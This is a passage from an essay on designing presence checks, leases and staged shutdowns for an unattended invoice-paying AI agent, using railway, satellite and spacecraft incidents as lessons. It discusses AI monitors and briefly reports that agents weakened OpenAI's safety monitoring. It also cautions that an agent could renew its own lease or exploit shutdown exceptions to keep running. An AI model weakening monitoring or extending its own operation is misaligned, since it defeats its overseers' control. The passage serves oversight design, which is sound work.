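The train had a dead man's pedal, which the driver had to hold in a middle position. Too much or too little pressure would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes. Investigators tested the system after the crash and found that it worked correctly. But a slumped driver who weighed more than 110 kg could hold the pedal there with the weight of his legs alone, and this driver weighed about 118 kg. On the trains the investigators measured, setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons of force, but it stayed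 set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons.

An instructor had reported the problem in November 1988. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it couldn't reproduce the problem, then said in 1991 that the problem was theoretically possible with a driver over 115 kg. The railway carried out several risk assessments over the following years but never corrected the fault.

Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging a flag between it and the desk. Investigators examined 29 other carriages, chosen at random, and all had marks that fitted a flag handle, though maintenance staff may have made some of them. Nothing suggested that the driver who died had done this.

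Drivers tested the system every day, and engineers checked the pedal every 90 days by pressing it until a light came on. These tests confirmed that the pedal could detect a foot, but not that it would detect a driver who had collapsed. After the crash, investigators asked police volunteers of the driver's build to slump at the controls of a simulator, and the pedal stayed set. The invoice firm should also test for the failure it fears, by having the employee deliberately ignore a check and seeing whether the payments stop.

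### Alerts that drivers answer without noticing

A weight can hold down a pedal but can't respond to a new request. *Systems Approach to the Design of Locomotive Fatigue Management Technologies* (Aboukhalil, 2006) describes how railways moved towards devices that demand a response. A French version of the pedal made drivers release and press it again periodically. Other trains had a button that drivers had to press before a timer ran out, which they found a nuisance. Later devices, called alerters in the United States, also accept ordinary actions such as moving the throttle, so a busy driver gets fewer alerts. Some adjust the timer to the train's speed and need about one response per mile, or one a minute at 60 miles an hour.

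Vigilance devices like these might have prevented the Waterfall crash, but they too have a weakness. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024) describes an accident near Port Hedland in Western Australia. The driver was working a fourth consecutive night shift and had slept badly. After two spider bites in the preceding months, the driver was afraid of another and was sleeping with the lights on. At about 4:30 am, the driver started an iron ore train moving towards another that had stopped ahead.

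The train's vigilance device ran on a 90-second cycle. If the driver touched no controls, a warning light flashed after 70 seconds, a tone began at 75 and reached full volume at 85, and the device applied the emergency brakes at 90. The driver answered the alerts four times by pressing a button, each time between 78 and 80 seconds into the cycle. Fourteen seconds after the fourth press, the train hit the one in front at 12 km/h, but nobody was hurt. The driver remembered setting off but had no memory of hearing or answering any of the alerts.

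In 1997, two coal trains collided at Beresfield in New South Wales after a crew passed signals at danger while still acknowledging a vigilance device that required a press at least every 60 seconds. Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000) studied the device in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* and concluded that people could operate it largely without conscious attention. They recommended improvements but expected these only to reduce the risk of another such accident. Aboukhalil mentions anecdotal reports of drivers making the button-pushing movement in bed at home.

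However, a short series of simulator studies funded by the Federal Railroad Administration (2024), the US railway safety regulator, did not find that drivers became less responsive to frequent alerts, though only a few drivers took part. A driver can also respond to every alert while inattentive, as the driver at Port Hedland did.

The timing of the answers may reveal more than their content. The Albany Advertiser reported that before a fatal collision at Jumperkine, near Perth, in 2019, the driver's responses slowed during the journey, but the vigilance system did not detect the fatigue. The invoice firm's program could record how long the employee takes to answer each check and alert the director if the time rises from the usual ten minutes to a day and a half.

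An employee may well click a weekly check-in email between two other tasks without thinking about the agent, as users of coding agents do with permission requests. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau concluded that vigilance devices can detect a driver who is absent or completely incapacitated but work less well when the driver is tired or distracted. A simple presence check probably has the same limits. It can detect that an employee has left or is in hospital, but it will rarely detect that someone still at their desk has stopped checking the payments.

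### What should count as an answer

A click is the easiest response to a check, but it is the weakest evidence that someone is still overseeing the agent. It proves only that someone received the message, and that person may no longer work for the firm. An employee who gets the check on their own phone might keep tapping "yes" for weeks after they leave, so the firm should send it through an account that it closes on their last day.

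Using ordinary activity as the check, such as opening the payments page, spares the employee an extra task, but the system has to be sure that a person did it. In August 2014, two freight trains collided head-on at Hoxie, Arkansas, killing two crew members. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) explains that one driver had switched on an automatic horn, which sounded for just over four minutes. On a series of 40 locomotives, probably including this one, every blast reset the alerter's timer as if the driver had touched a control.

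The regulator couldn't determine whether an alarm would have prevented the collision, and the driver may have been resetting the alerter by hand as well. The railway has since modified the locomotives. US rules now allow only a direct action by the driver to reset the timer.

Office software can also answer the check when no one is there. If the firm's program accepts any reply to its email, an out-of-office message will pass the check every week while the employee is away. Security software that opens links to scan them could register as a click, and an AI assistant with access to the employee's mailbox could reply without the employee ever seeing the email. The firm should test for each of these before it relies on the switch. It should never count the invoice agent's own activity as a sign that the employee is present.

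Watching the person directly is difficult. Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*, tested a camera system on nine train drivers in a simulator, five of whom also wore eye-tracking glasses. The camera lost sight of drivers' faces when they shifted in their seats or stood up, which they did more as they grew tired, so it tended to lose data when the data mattered most. The glasses slipped, and for one driver they lost track of the pupils for five minutes. Neither system was reliable enough to assess a driver from minute to minute. A camera in an office would also be intrusive, and would at best show that the employee was looking at a screen.

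A question that only an informed person can answer gives better evidence of attention than a button press. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1999), the National Transportation Safety Board asked the US rail regulator to require a "cognitive alerter system" that train drivers could not reset by reflex. The regulator had earlier funded a prototype that would stop drivers from resetting the alerter while dozing, but the contractor withdrew, saying there was no market for it. *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) compared a simple mental task with a standard alerter, but the first phase had only four participants, all students. The case for questions therefore rests more on the known weakness of buttons than on proof that questions work.

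If the program asks "Did any supplier's account number change last week?", the answer will nearly always be no, so the employee can soon answer without looking. The program could instead ask for the last four digits of the account that received Tuesday's largest payment, and ask whether they match the supplier's contract. The employee has to open the bank's records to answer, and the program can compare the digits with those records. The agent's own summary shouldn't contain the digits, or the employee could copy them from there. At five minutes a week, the check takes a little over four hours a year.

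### GitHub's 60-day rule

A dead man's switch can use ordinary activity as the signal that someone is still there. GitHub, where developers store and share code, can run a set of commands, called a workflow, on a schedule. According to its documentation in July 2025, GitHub automatically disabled scheduled workflows in a public repository after 60 days without activity there.

GitHub's practice of suspending scheduled workflows when a project's code stops changing produces false alarms for finished software, because a workflow can be useful every day even if the code no longer needs to change. *How to prevent GitHub from suspending your cronjob based triggers* offers a tool that makes a dummy change to the code after 50 days without a real one, so that the schedule can run indefinitely. Its users may have good reasons for this, but the tool will also keep the workflow running after they have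 all left. An agent that regularly saved notes in its own repository would probably keep its workflow running too, without anyone intending it.

Another tool, *warn-workflow-about-to-be-disabled-action*, sends a warning before the deadline and leaves the decision to a person. But the warning goes to the user who triggered the schedule, who may no longer be there. The rule wouldn't have protected the invoice firm either, because it covers only public repositories and a firm would normally keep its payment software private. Even if the rule did apply, the agent could pay out 240,000 euros in 60 days.

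Automatic expiry in products made for agents raises the same questions. Microsoft's access packages are safer than its inactivity policy because they depend on a person's action rather than the agent's. Before relying on any such feature, a planner should find out whose activity resets the timer, who receives the warning, and whether expiry removes the agent's permissions or only pauses its schedule. The surest way is to set up a harmless agent and leave it unattended until the deadline passes.

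### How often to ask

Suppose the employee answers Monday's check at nine and leaves for good a minute later. The next check goes out seven days later and the grace period lasts two more, so the agent runs unattended for nine days. If the employee leaves just before a check, the agent runs unattended for only two. If the employee leaves at a random time, the average is 5.5 days. In general, the longest unattended time is the interval between checks plus the grace period, and the average is half the interval plus the grace period.

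More frequent checks cause more false alarms, in which the employee is still in charge but fails to answer. If an employee who is still in charge misses 2% of checks, 52 weekly checks will produce about one false alarm a year. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^52, or 65%.

| Check | Grace period | Longest unattended time | Average unattended time | Average paid out in that time | False alarms at a 2% miss rate |
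|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1 day | 2 days | 1.5 days | 6,000 euros | 7 a year |
| Weekly | 2 days | 9 days | 5.5 days | 22,000 euros | 1 a year |
| Every 30 days | 7 days | 37 days | 22 days | 88,000 euros | 1 every four years |

The miss rate will vary from row to row, because people miss far more checks when they have one day to answer than when they have seven. Daily checks would therefore cause more than seven false alarms a year, and monthly checks would cause fewer than the table suggests. The firm would lose the full amounts only if a fault diverted every payment from the moment the employee left.

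The right interval between checks depends on how quickly the agent can do harm. The Waterfall train overturned about 70 seconds after the driver applied full power, and many vigilance devices of the time had cycles longer than that. If the invoice firm couldn't survive losing the 36,000 euros that the agent can pay out in nine days, it needs a lower payment limit or more frequent checks.

False alarms delay payments and can make the check a nuisance, which gives employees a reason to automate their answers, as some GitHub users did. Sending the check on a Monday or Tuesday helps prevent false alarms, because a two-day grace period that starts on Friday falls mostly on the weekend.

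After the Port Hedland collision, the mining company BHP proposed randomising the intervals between alerts and requiring different responses, so that drivers couldn't rely on muscle memory. If the invoice firm made the gap between checks equally likely to be any length from four to ten days, the average unattended time would rise only from 5.5 to 5.7 days, although the longest would rise from nine to 12. Varying the question would probably help more, because an employee who is asked once a week is unlikely to develop a reflex but has time to get used to the question.

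All these figures hold only if an answer proves someone is in charge. Suppose instead that the employee stays at the firm, no longer looks at the payments, and still clicks 98% of the checks. The switch will act only when they miss one, which takes about 350 days on average. By then the agent will have paid out 1.4 million euros. If the firm asks a question that an inattentive employee gets wrong half the time, and treats a wrong answer like silence, the average falls to 12.5 days and 50,000 euros.

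### Adding a second contact

The firm can reduce false alarms by asking a second person, such as the office manager, before the switch acts. If the office manager also misses 2% of checks, for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same check 0.04% of the time, and the chance of a false alarm during the year drops from 65% to about 2%.

The employee and the office manager often miss checks for related reasons, though. A 2% miss rate means about one missed check a year. If the employee always misses the one that arrives while the firm is closed for Christmas, the office manager will miss it too, and adding a second contact doesn't help. Even if only half of the misses come from shared closures, the yearly chance of a false alarm is about 41%. A failed mail server or an expired domain would also keep both people from responding.

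An outside accountant, whom the program contacts by phone, would be more independent. For a planned closure, the firm could name someone to cover or pause the agent. Extending the grace period instead would leave the agent unwatched when the firm knows nobody is there, and the agent would pay out 56,000 euros over a two-week closure.

A second contact can also hide an absence. If the office manager clicks "yes" every week on behalf of an employee who has left, the switch will never act. Aboukhalil found a mild version of this trade-off in a simulation of two drowsiness detectors on a train. Sounding an alarm only when both detected drowsiness cut false alarms about tenfold but missed a few percent more real cases. The invoice firm can limit the risk by contacting the office manager only after the employee has been silent for a day. The office manager's answer should not count as the employee's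 own, but should give the firm a fixed time to find the employee or appoint a replacement.

The office manager also has to know what to do. The Waterfall train had a guard at the other end who could have applied the emergency brakes. The railway relied on guards to protect passengers if a driver was incapacitated, but it hadn't trained them to recognise a speeding train. This guard was probably very tired, and he was used to high speeds on that line. He realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, which was too late. Some guards were reluctant to challenge a driver, so a second contact at the invoice firm needs written permission to suspend the agent without first reaching the employee.

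### Whether software can keep watch instead

A firm that struggles to keep people attentive might prefer to have software watch the agent. The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes monitors that follow an agent's behaviour, flag anomalies, and either stop the agent or alert a person. The report argues that the need for monitoring depends on how much harm an action could do, whether anyone can reverse it, and how much freedom the agent has. The invoice agent makes payments that are hard to reverse and keeps a memory between runs, so it needs a monitor more than an agent that summarises news does. The report also warns that a monitor can cost about as much to run as the agent itself.

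A monitor that can stop the agent replaces a person for some faults. It can hold a payment to a changed account overnight, when no employee is watching. But it can act only on problems its rules or data cover. A monitor that compared invoices with orders would have approved the old cleaning company's bills, and one that relies on supplier records the agent can edit may miss a changed account number.

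Somebody has to read the monitor's alerts and decide the cases it can't settle. Suppose the agent makes 7,300 payments a year and gets 999 in 1,000 right, which leaves about seven bad ones. A monitor that catches 90% of bad payments and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will flag six or seven of the bad payments along with 73 good ones, so only about one alert in 12 will be real. The Partnership on AI warns that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm the people it alerts, and even with this fairly accurate one, the person reading the alerts would learn to expect false alarms.

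The firm needs to decide who receives an alert and what happens if nobody responds. If the monitor only emails the employee who set it up, it becomes useless when that person leaves. A safer monitor first holds a suspicious payment, then alerts the employee, and contacts the office manager if nobody responds within a few hours. The payment stays on hold until a person releases it.

The monitor can also crash unnoticed, so the firm can test it and the employee together. Once a week, at a varying time, the program gives the monitor a harmless fake payment with a changed account number. The monitor should raise an alert, and the employee should reject the payment and say what is wrong with it. If no correct answer arrives within the grace period, the monitor, the alert system or the employee has failed, and the switch should act without waiting to find out which.

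## Deciding what the agent does when no one answers

If the employee misses a presence check, the dead man's switch suspends the invoice agent's payments. This works for an agent whose main risk is paying the wrong people, but stopping can also do harm. A system's safe state is the one in which it does the least harm when unattended, and some systems have to keep running to stay in it. In 2013, a parked train ran away after firefighters switched off its engine. By contrast, a satellite threatened to disrupt neighbouring satellites' broadcasts for months in 2010 because its operator couldn't switch it off.

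### The train that needed its engine

At about 22:50 on 5 July 2013, a driver working alone parked a freight train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, for a colleague to collect in the morning. The train was carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil. The rules required the hand brakes alone to hold it, which would have taken at least 17 hand brakes and possibly 26, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. The driver set only seven. He tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the train did not move and seven seemed to be enough.

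The air brakes needed compressed air from a running engine. The driver left one locomotive running for the night, although it had been smoking heavily, and it caught fire soon after he left. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The railway sent a track foreman who had no background in operating locomotives. He and the firefighters discussed the train with the traffic controller and then left.

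The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* gives the timing from the locomotive's recorder. The engine stopped at 23:58. About 15 minutes later, pressure in the locomotives' brakes began to fall by roughly one pound per square inch a minute. The train started to roll at 00:58, reached 65 miles an hour and derailed seven miles away in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where fires and explosions killed 47 people.

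The train also had automatic brakes, which come on when the pressure drops in a pipe running the length of the train, but the air leaked too slowly to set them off. When investigators repeated the sequence with a similar train, switching off the breakers didn't apply the brakes either.

The firefighters reasonably shut off the burning engine, not knowing that it was also helping to hold the train. Before choosing "off" as an agent's safe state, a planner should ask what the agent prevents while it is running. Suppose the invoice firm's bank pays every queued invoice at five o'clock unless the agent has put a hold on it. If the agent stopped, the bank would pay even the invoices that the agent would have held as suspicious. The firm should instead have the bank pay only invoices that have been explicitly released.

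The train's brakes passed the driver's test only because the air brakes were still helping to hold it. The firm should therefore test its safe state with the agent and everything that supports it switched off. The train stood still for an hour after its engine stopped, so a five-minute test would not have revealed the problem. The firm's test should last through at least one full round of payments, with everything still switched off.

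### The satellite that kept broadcasting

Galaxy 15, which relayed television programmes across North America for the satellite company Intelsat, stopped responding to commands on 5 April 2010. Clark (2011), in *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie*, reports that Intelsat blamed a static discharge that affected the satellite's software. By mid-May the company had sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands without regaining control, according to SatNews' *Galaxy 15 ‘Zombiesat’ Gone Wrong* (2010).

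At first it helped that the satellite was still transmitting, because, as SpaceNews noted, this gave Intelsat time to move another satellite into position before customers lost service. But Galaxy 15 could no longer hold its place in orbit, and it drifted towards other satellites while rebroadcasting any signal it received in its frequency band. *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011) compared it to an "open microphone".

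Intelsat and the neighbouring operators had to manage 15 close passes between Galaxy 15 and other satellites, two of them within 0.4 degrees, according to *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie*. They prevented any major disruption. Midway through its drift, Galaxy 15 moved too far to provide a navigation service for air traffic in Alaska, but it was still a threat to other satellites.

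Galaxy 15 stopped transmitting in December, after it lost its lock on the sun and its batteries ran down. Satellite Today's *Intelsat Restores Power to Galaxy 15; Recovery Efforts Underway* (2010) reports that its command unit then reset as designed. Clark dates the reset to 17 December and Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite* to 23 December, but on either date the built-in remedy had taken more than eight months to work.

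In October, while Galaxy 15 was still adrift, Intelsat changed the software on its similar satellites so that they stop transmitting after 21 days without a command. Galaxy 15 got the same change after its recovery. If that rule had been in place in April, and the discharge hadn't also disabled the timer, Galaxy 15 would have stopped transmitting on 26 April. Three weeks may be enough time to bring in a replacement, and the cutoff limits how far a satellite can drift while still transmitting.

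An unattended agent may also be useful at first. The invoice agent would probably keep paying the right suppliers until an order ended or an account number changed.

### Safe states chosen in advance

Engineers who build cars, drones and spacecraft have to decide what the machine does when nobody responds in time. Their designs differ in how long the machine waits and where it ends up.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which has 57 parties, covers systems that steer and drive a car within its lane, at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request and keeps driving. It must escalate the request within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. It turns on the hazard lights and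 slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 360 metres in the ten seconds and another 160 metres while braking.

The car must stop where the risk is lowest. If the system can change lanes, this may be the hard shoulder. Otherwise, it is usually the car's own lane. The car then stays there until a person acts.

The system also checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or using the controls. If it has detected fewer than two signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and after 15 more seconds it must ask the driver to take over. Before a known motorway exit that it can't handle, it must ask early enough to stop before the exit if nobody answers. The invoice firm could apply the same rule to the date its agent's model is retired, by asking for a decision early enough to wind the agent down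 before then.

A large drone can't stop in the air if it loses contact with its pilot. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, describes proposed rules for what it should do instead. The drone waits 30 seconds before declaring the link lost if it is within 30 nautical miles of its departure or arrival airport, and 240 seconds elsewhere. It then signals the loss to air traffic controllers with the code 7400, which the FAA's *N JO 7110.724* (2016) set aside for this purpose. In general, the drone first continues on its current route, which gives controllers time to move other aircraft out of its way. Under US guidance from 2023, an arriving drone flies as far as controllers had already cleared it to go, follows the published approach in its flight plan, and lands.

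Controllers can't give instructions to a drone that has lost contact, so they need to predict its route. The procedure for lost contact assumes that the drone can land by itself, although Sakakeeny and colleagues note that no landing system had yet been certified for routine uncrewed use. An agent's safe state may also depend on something untested, such as an automatic email to suppliers.

Spacecraft can wait much longer. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes a timer that counts down, usually from several days, and restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If it reaches zero, the spacecraft responds as though it can no longer receive commands. Cassini, which explored Saturn, would then switch off non-essential equipment and wait 15 hours for controllers to make contact. If they didn't, it would begin switching to spare parts in its radio system, pausing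 five to seven hours between groups of changes. Most of Cassini's automatic fault responses eventually stopped so that a false alarm couldn't make them run forever, but this one repeated until a command got through.

Cassini's safe state therefore included searching for a way to reach people. The invoice firm's program could similarly suspend the payments and then try the office manager, the director and the outside accountant in turn, instead of resending the employee the same email.

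Some agents already have a simple safe state, which is to pause. OpenAI describes a monitor that follows a model's actions over a long session and can pause the session and alert the user. A pause prevents further damage if nothing depends on the work. But if the user has left for good, no one will answer the alert, so the firm still has to decide what to do with a session that has been paused for a day or a week.

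### When others depend on the service

NASA prepared Voyager 2 to keep working even if it could no longer receive commands. After one of its radio receivers failed in 1978, engineers stored a backup plan on board. Green, of theLogBook.com, writes that a later version included observations of Saturn and Uranus, which Voyager 2 didn't reach until 1986. The *Voyager 30 Year Plan* describes the same approach for the later mission. Continuing posed little danger to anyone, and stopping would have lost observations that nobody could repeat.

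An agent should likewise continue if stopping it would quickly hurt people who rely on it and it can do little damage on its own. For example, an agent might read the temperatures of a pharmacy's refrigerators and phone the pharmacist if one gets too warm. If its operator disappears, medicines could spoil unnoticed if it were switched off, while leaving it on would at worst cause some unnecessary phone calls. Its safe state is to keep running and tell the pharmacist that it needs a new operator.

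The choice is harder for an agent that can cause losses. Suppose again that the invoice agent has a 1 in 500 chance each day of starting to send every payment to the wrong account. Over T unattended days, the expected loss is roughly 1/500 × 4,000 × T²/2, or 4T² euros. That is about 320 euros for nine days and 14,000 for 60. If stopping the agent cost the firm 50 euros a day in late fees, nine days would cost 450 euros and 60 days 3,000. On average, letting the agent continue would be cheaper for absences of up to about 12 days, and stopping it would be cheaper for longer ones.

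Nobody knows at the start how long an absence will last. The firm may also have badly misjudged the daily chance of a fault, and although the average loss is 320 euros, the agent could lose 36,000. If others need the service at once, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent continue for a fixed time under a low spending limit. The invoice firm can be stricter. Many invoices allow weeks to pay, so late fees would seldom start on the first day of a pause.

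### Permissions that end by themselves

An owner can send an agent a command to stop, but the command may not arrive or may have no effect, as Intelsat found. A lease avoids this problem because the agent's permission expires unless somebody renews it.

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, introduced leases for computers that share files. A computer often keeps its own copy of a file from a central server because reading the copy is faster. Before the server lets anyone else change the file, it must make sure nobody will keep relying on the old copy. It can ask the computer that holds the copy, but if that computer has crashed, the server might wait forever for a reply. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the server grants each copy for a fixed term, called a lease, that the holder can renew. If the holder doesn't reply, the server waits for the lease to end and then allows the change.

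As a result, a crash or a lost message can delay the change but can't make a computer rely on an outdated file. Shorter leases mean shorter delays. In notes on *Leases*, one reader gives ten seconds as an example and points out that the method relies on the computers' clocks agreeing. The invoice firm's bank should therefore check the end date by its own clock rather than rely on the agent to stop in time.

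Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers machines that crash or lose contact, but not ones that behave arbitrarily or deceptively. A lease won't help if the agent can renew it. Both renewal and stopping must be outside the agent's control, because agents have taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, as the company disclosed in October 2026.

The firm can apply leases to three things:

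- **Credentials.** The bank authorisation ends after a week unless the employee answers the presence check. The same should apply to every other key that can move money, since one permanent key would defeat the arrangement.
- **Budgets.** The agent pays from a separate account that holds only one week's money, and each answer to a check releases the next week's. The firm can also prepay the model provider and turn off automatic top-ups. The agent should check both balances before it starts a batch, so that it doesn't run out halfway through.
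- **Scheduled runs.** The firm books a fixed number of hourly runs, such as 240 for ten days, and each answer books more. A platform that restores the schedule after a crash will then restore only the runs that remain.

The drawback is that an agent may stop when nothing is wrong. The employee might answer on time, but a fault in the firm's mail server could lose the answer. If all 20 of a firm's agents depend on the same renewal program, one failure could stop them all. Santos-Grueiro, who tested how agents act on withdrawn approvals, also built a system in which the approval service can grant an expiring permission for one exact action. The system refuses the action if the required evidence is missing, so an outage at the approval service can block legitimate work, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges.

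Longer leases cause fewer accidental stops. With a nine-day authorisation and a weekly check, the employee can answer up to two days late without interrupting any payments. But if the employee has gone, another 4,000 euros can go out unwatched for each extra day. The office manager should also be able to renew the authorisation directly with the bank, in case the renewal program has failed.

### Four stages between silence and a full stop

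An agent doesn't have to go straight from full operation to a complete stop. It can give up its activities in four stages:

1. It makes no new commitments.
2. It does nothing irreversible.
3. It takes on no new work, and finishes or returns what is still open.
4. It stops.

New commitments are the first thing to stop, because somebody will have to keep them. A travel agency's booking system, for example, might stop accepting new trips as soon as its operator misses a check, but keep paying deposits for trips that customers have already booked. If it stopped paying deposits first, it would still be selling trips it couldn't secure.

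A planner can place any action by asking three questions in order and stopping at the first "yes":

1. Will somebody have to follow it up? If so, it ends at stage one.
2. Might the firm be unable to undo it a month later? If so, it ends at stage two.
3. Does it begin new work? If so, it ends at stage three.

Anything else can continue until stage four. For the invoice agent, the first two stages can start together when the presence check goes out on Monday at nine, because a short delay in paying does little harm:

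| Action | Reason for its place | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a supplier that a payment is coming | Somebody has to make the payment | Stage one, Monday at nine |
| Query a bill | Somebody has to deal with the reply | Stage one, Monday at nine |
| Pay an invoice | The bank may be unable to recover the money | Stage two, Monday at nine |
| Change a supplier's account number | The firm can undo this only if it has a separate copy of the old number | Stage two, Monday at nine |
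| Match a new invoice with an order | It begins new work | Stage three, Wednesday at nine |
| List the held payments for the office manager | It returns open work to a person | Stage four, Thursday at nine |

If the employee answers at ten past nine on Monday, the agent returns to normal, having delayed at most one hourly run. If nobody answers by Wednesday, about 40 payments worth 8,000 euros will be waiting, and the office manager gets the list.

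The firm can enforce most of this with leases of different lengths. The bank authorisation and the right to edit supplier records last seven days, while the email account and the schedule last ten. From Monday at nine until somebody answers, the mail system should send only messages the firm wrote in advance. One of these messages could tell suppliers that payments have paused and give them a person's phone number. Suppliers would then know what to expect, as air traffic controllers do when a drone loses contact.

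The agent may have developed a fault while its operators were away, so it is safer to have an ordinary script send the list and the messages. For the same reason, the agent should return work to a person if finishing it needs an irreversible step.

A few tasks will be exceptions, because leaving them half done is worse than finishing them. Cassini's designers gave critical events, such as manoeuvres with only one chance of success, priority over the spacecraft's safety until those events were complete. An agent moving a customer database to a new server might similarly need to finish the move or restore the old version before it stops. People should write the list of exceptions in advance, because an agent that decides for itself what counts as critical could use the exception to keep going.

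At stage four, the agent stops but its records remain, so whoever takes over can still decide whether to restart it or shut it down permanently.

### How much can go out before payments stop

With a weekly check and two days' grace, the invoice agent could pay out up to 36,000 euros before it loses permission to pay. Holding payments as soon as the check goes out cuts the longest unwatched time from nine days to seven and the maximum payout to 28,000 euros. If the employee leaves at a random time, the same change cuts the average payout from 22,000 euros to 14,000.

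These totals assume the agent keeps to its usual pace. The firm's register allows it up to 6,000 euros a day, so a faulty agent could pay out 42,000 euros in seven days. To be sure of the maximum, the firm has to calculate it from the limit the bank enforces.

Suppose the firm can afford to lose no more than 10,000 euros. With a weekly check and an immediate hold, it needs a daily cap of 10,000/7, or about 1,400 euros. That covers only seven of the agent's 20 daily payments, and the bank would reject any single invoice above 1,400 euros. More frequent checks would allow a higher cap:

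| Arrangement | Longest time before payments stop | Paid out at 4,000 euros a day | Daily cap for a 10,000-euro limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly check, payments continue for two days' grace | 9 days | 36,000 euros | 1,100 euros |
| Weekly check, immediate hold | 7 days | 28,000 euros | 1,400 euros |
| Check every Monday and Thursday, immediate hold | 4 days | 16,000 euros | 2,500 euros |
| Check every two days, immediate hold | 2 days | 8,000 euros | 5,000 euros |

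Checking every two days would let the agent make all its usual payments within the 10,000-euro limit. At five minutes each, the checks would take about 15 hours a year instead of four, and some would fall on weekends. An employee who has to answer that often may also start answering without looking, and then the agent could go unwatched for much longer than two days.

The firm could instead keep the weekly check and have the employee release the other 13 or so payments each day. The firm would keep its 10,000-euro limit but lose much of the time the agent saves.

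A third option is to have the bank apply the daily cap of 1,400 euros only to accounts that nobody at the firm has confirmed, and allow up to 4,000 euros a day to confirmed suppliers. Most ordinary payments would go through, while a fraudster with a new account number could take at most 9,800 euros in a week. The firm could still lose more than 10,000 euros in total, because the agent might pay confirmed suppliers twice or keep paying a cleaning company that no longer works there. Those suppliers are easier to trace than a fraudster, so the firm would have a better chance of getting the money back.

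## Handing over, restarting or retiring an agent

Once the invoice agent has stopped, the firm can restart it if the employee comes back from hospital. If the employee has left, a colleague has to take over the agent first. If nobody will take it over, or nobody can say what it is for, the firm should retire it.

### Who rescues an abandoned project

Open-source projects show how takeovers go when nobody has planned them. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,932 popular GitHub projects and estimates the "truck factor" of each, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. The estimate is the smallest number of developers who together were main authors of at least half the files. The truck factor was one in 57% of the projects.

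By their count, 315 projects (16%) lost all their main developers, and 128 of those (41%) recovered by attracting a new one. Nearly two thirds of the recoveries came within a year, so only about a quarter of the abandoned projects recovered in that time.

In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, including many less popular ones. About 90% had lost their main developers at least once, and only 27% of those recovered. Popularity may explain some of the gap between 16% and 90%, but the definitions of a loss probably matter too. Avelino and colleagues counted a loss only if someone else was still changing the code a year later, while Nourry and colleagues seem to have included projects where all work had stopped.

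In the 2019 study, 86% of recoveries depended on a single new developer, as did 96% in the 2024 study. A rescued project could therefore be as fragile as before, and about 7,000 projects in the larger study lost their main developers more than once. In the 2019 study the surviving projects were younger than the others, but in the 2024 study they were older, so a planner can't predict much from a project's age.

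Familiarity with the project seems to help. In 59% of the recoveries that Avelino and colleagues found, at least one of the new main developers had contributed before the old ones left. The researchers surveyed 33 developers who had taken over projects, and about half said they stepped in because they used the software themselves. They mentioned lack of time most often as an obstacle, followed by getting permission to change the main copy of the code, in some cases because the people who could grant it had gone.

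A firm can assign a successor instead of waiting for a volunteer, so these survival rates don't apply to it, but the obstacles still do. An office manager who is made the invoice agent's new operator on top of a full week's work, without a login for the hosting account, lacks the time and access to oversee it.

### Handing the agent over

While the employee is still at the firm, the director can arrange a handover in this order:

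1. Hold the agent's payments, so that nothing irreversible happens while two people each think the other is watching.
2. Free some of the newcomer's time. Checking every payment properly takes an hour a day, and a newcomer should start by doing that.
3. Give the newcomer their own access to the bank, the hosting account and the agent's mailbox, and have them log in to each.
4. Go through a written handover note together. It should cover the agent's purpose, its permissions, its open commitments, its known faults and how to stop it. The newcomer then explains the agent back to the employee.
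5. Have the newcomer stop the agent and start it again without help.
6. Replace the agent's keys, and redirect its alerts and presence checks to the newcomer.
7. Enter the newcomer in the register.

Updating the register comes last because it is the easiest step and the most misleading one to do early. If the director does it first and the other steps are delayed, the firm's records will name an operator who can't log in.

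Another common mistake is to leave the whole handover until the employee's last afternoon. *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022) cites research in which newcomers took a long time to understand a project as deeply as the core developer they replaced. It also notes that people who leave may be available for questions later, so the director should ask for a phone number but shouldn't rely on the former employee to answer it.

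If the employee has already left, the newcomer has to write the handover note alone, using the register, the bank's records and the mailbox. Payments should stay on hold until the note is finished.

### Whether the logs are enough

An agent that records every action might seem to need no handover note. But a newcomer who looked for the same five things in the invoice agent's logs would find gaps in all of them:

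| What the newcomer needs | What the logs show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent pays invoices that match orders | It should stop once the new accounting system takes over |
| Permissions | Those the agent has used | Those it has never used, such as access to a second bank account |
| Open commitments | Promises the agent made by email | Promises the employee made by phone |
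| Known faults | Errors the software detected | Silent faults, and mistakes the employee always fixed by hand |
| How to stop it | Earlier stops, if there were any | Whether the newcomer's own login allows it |

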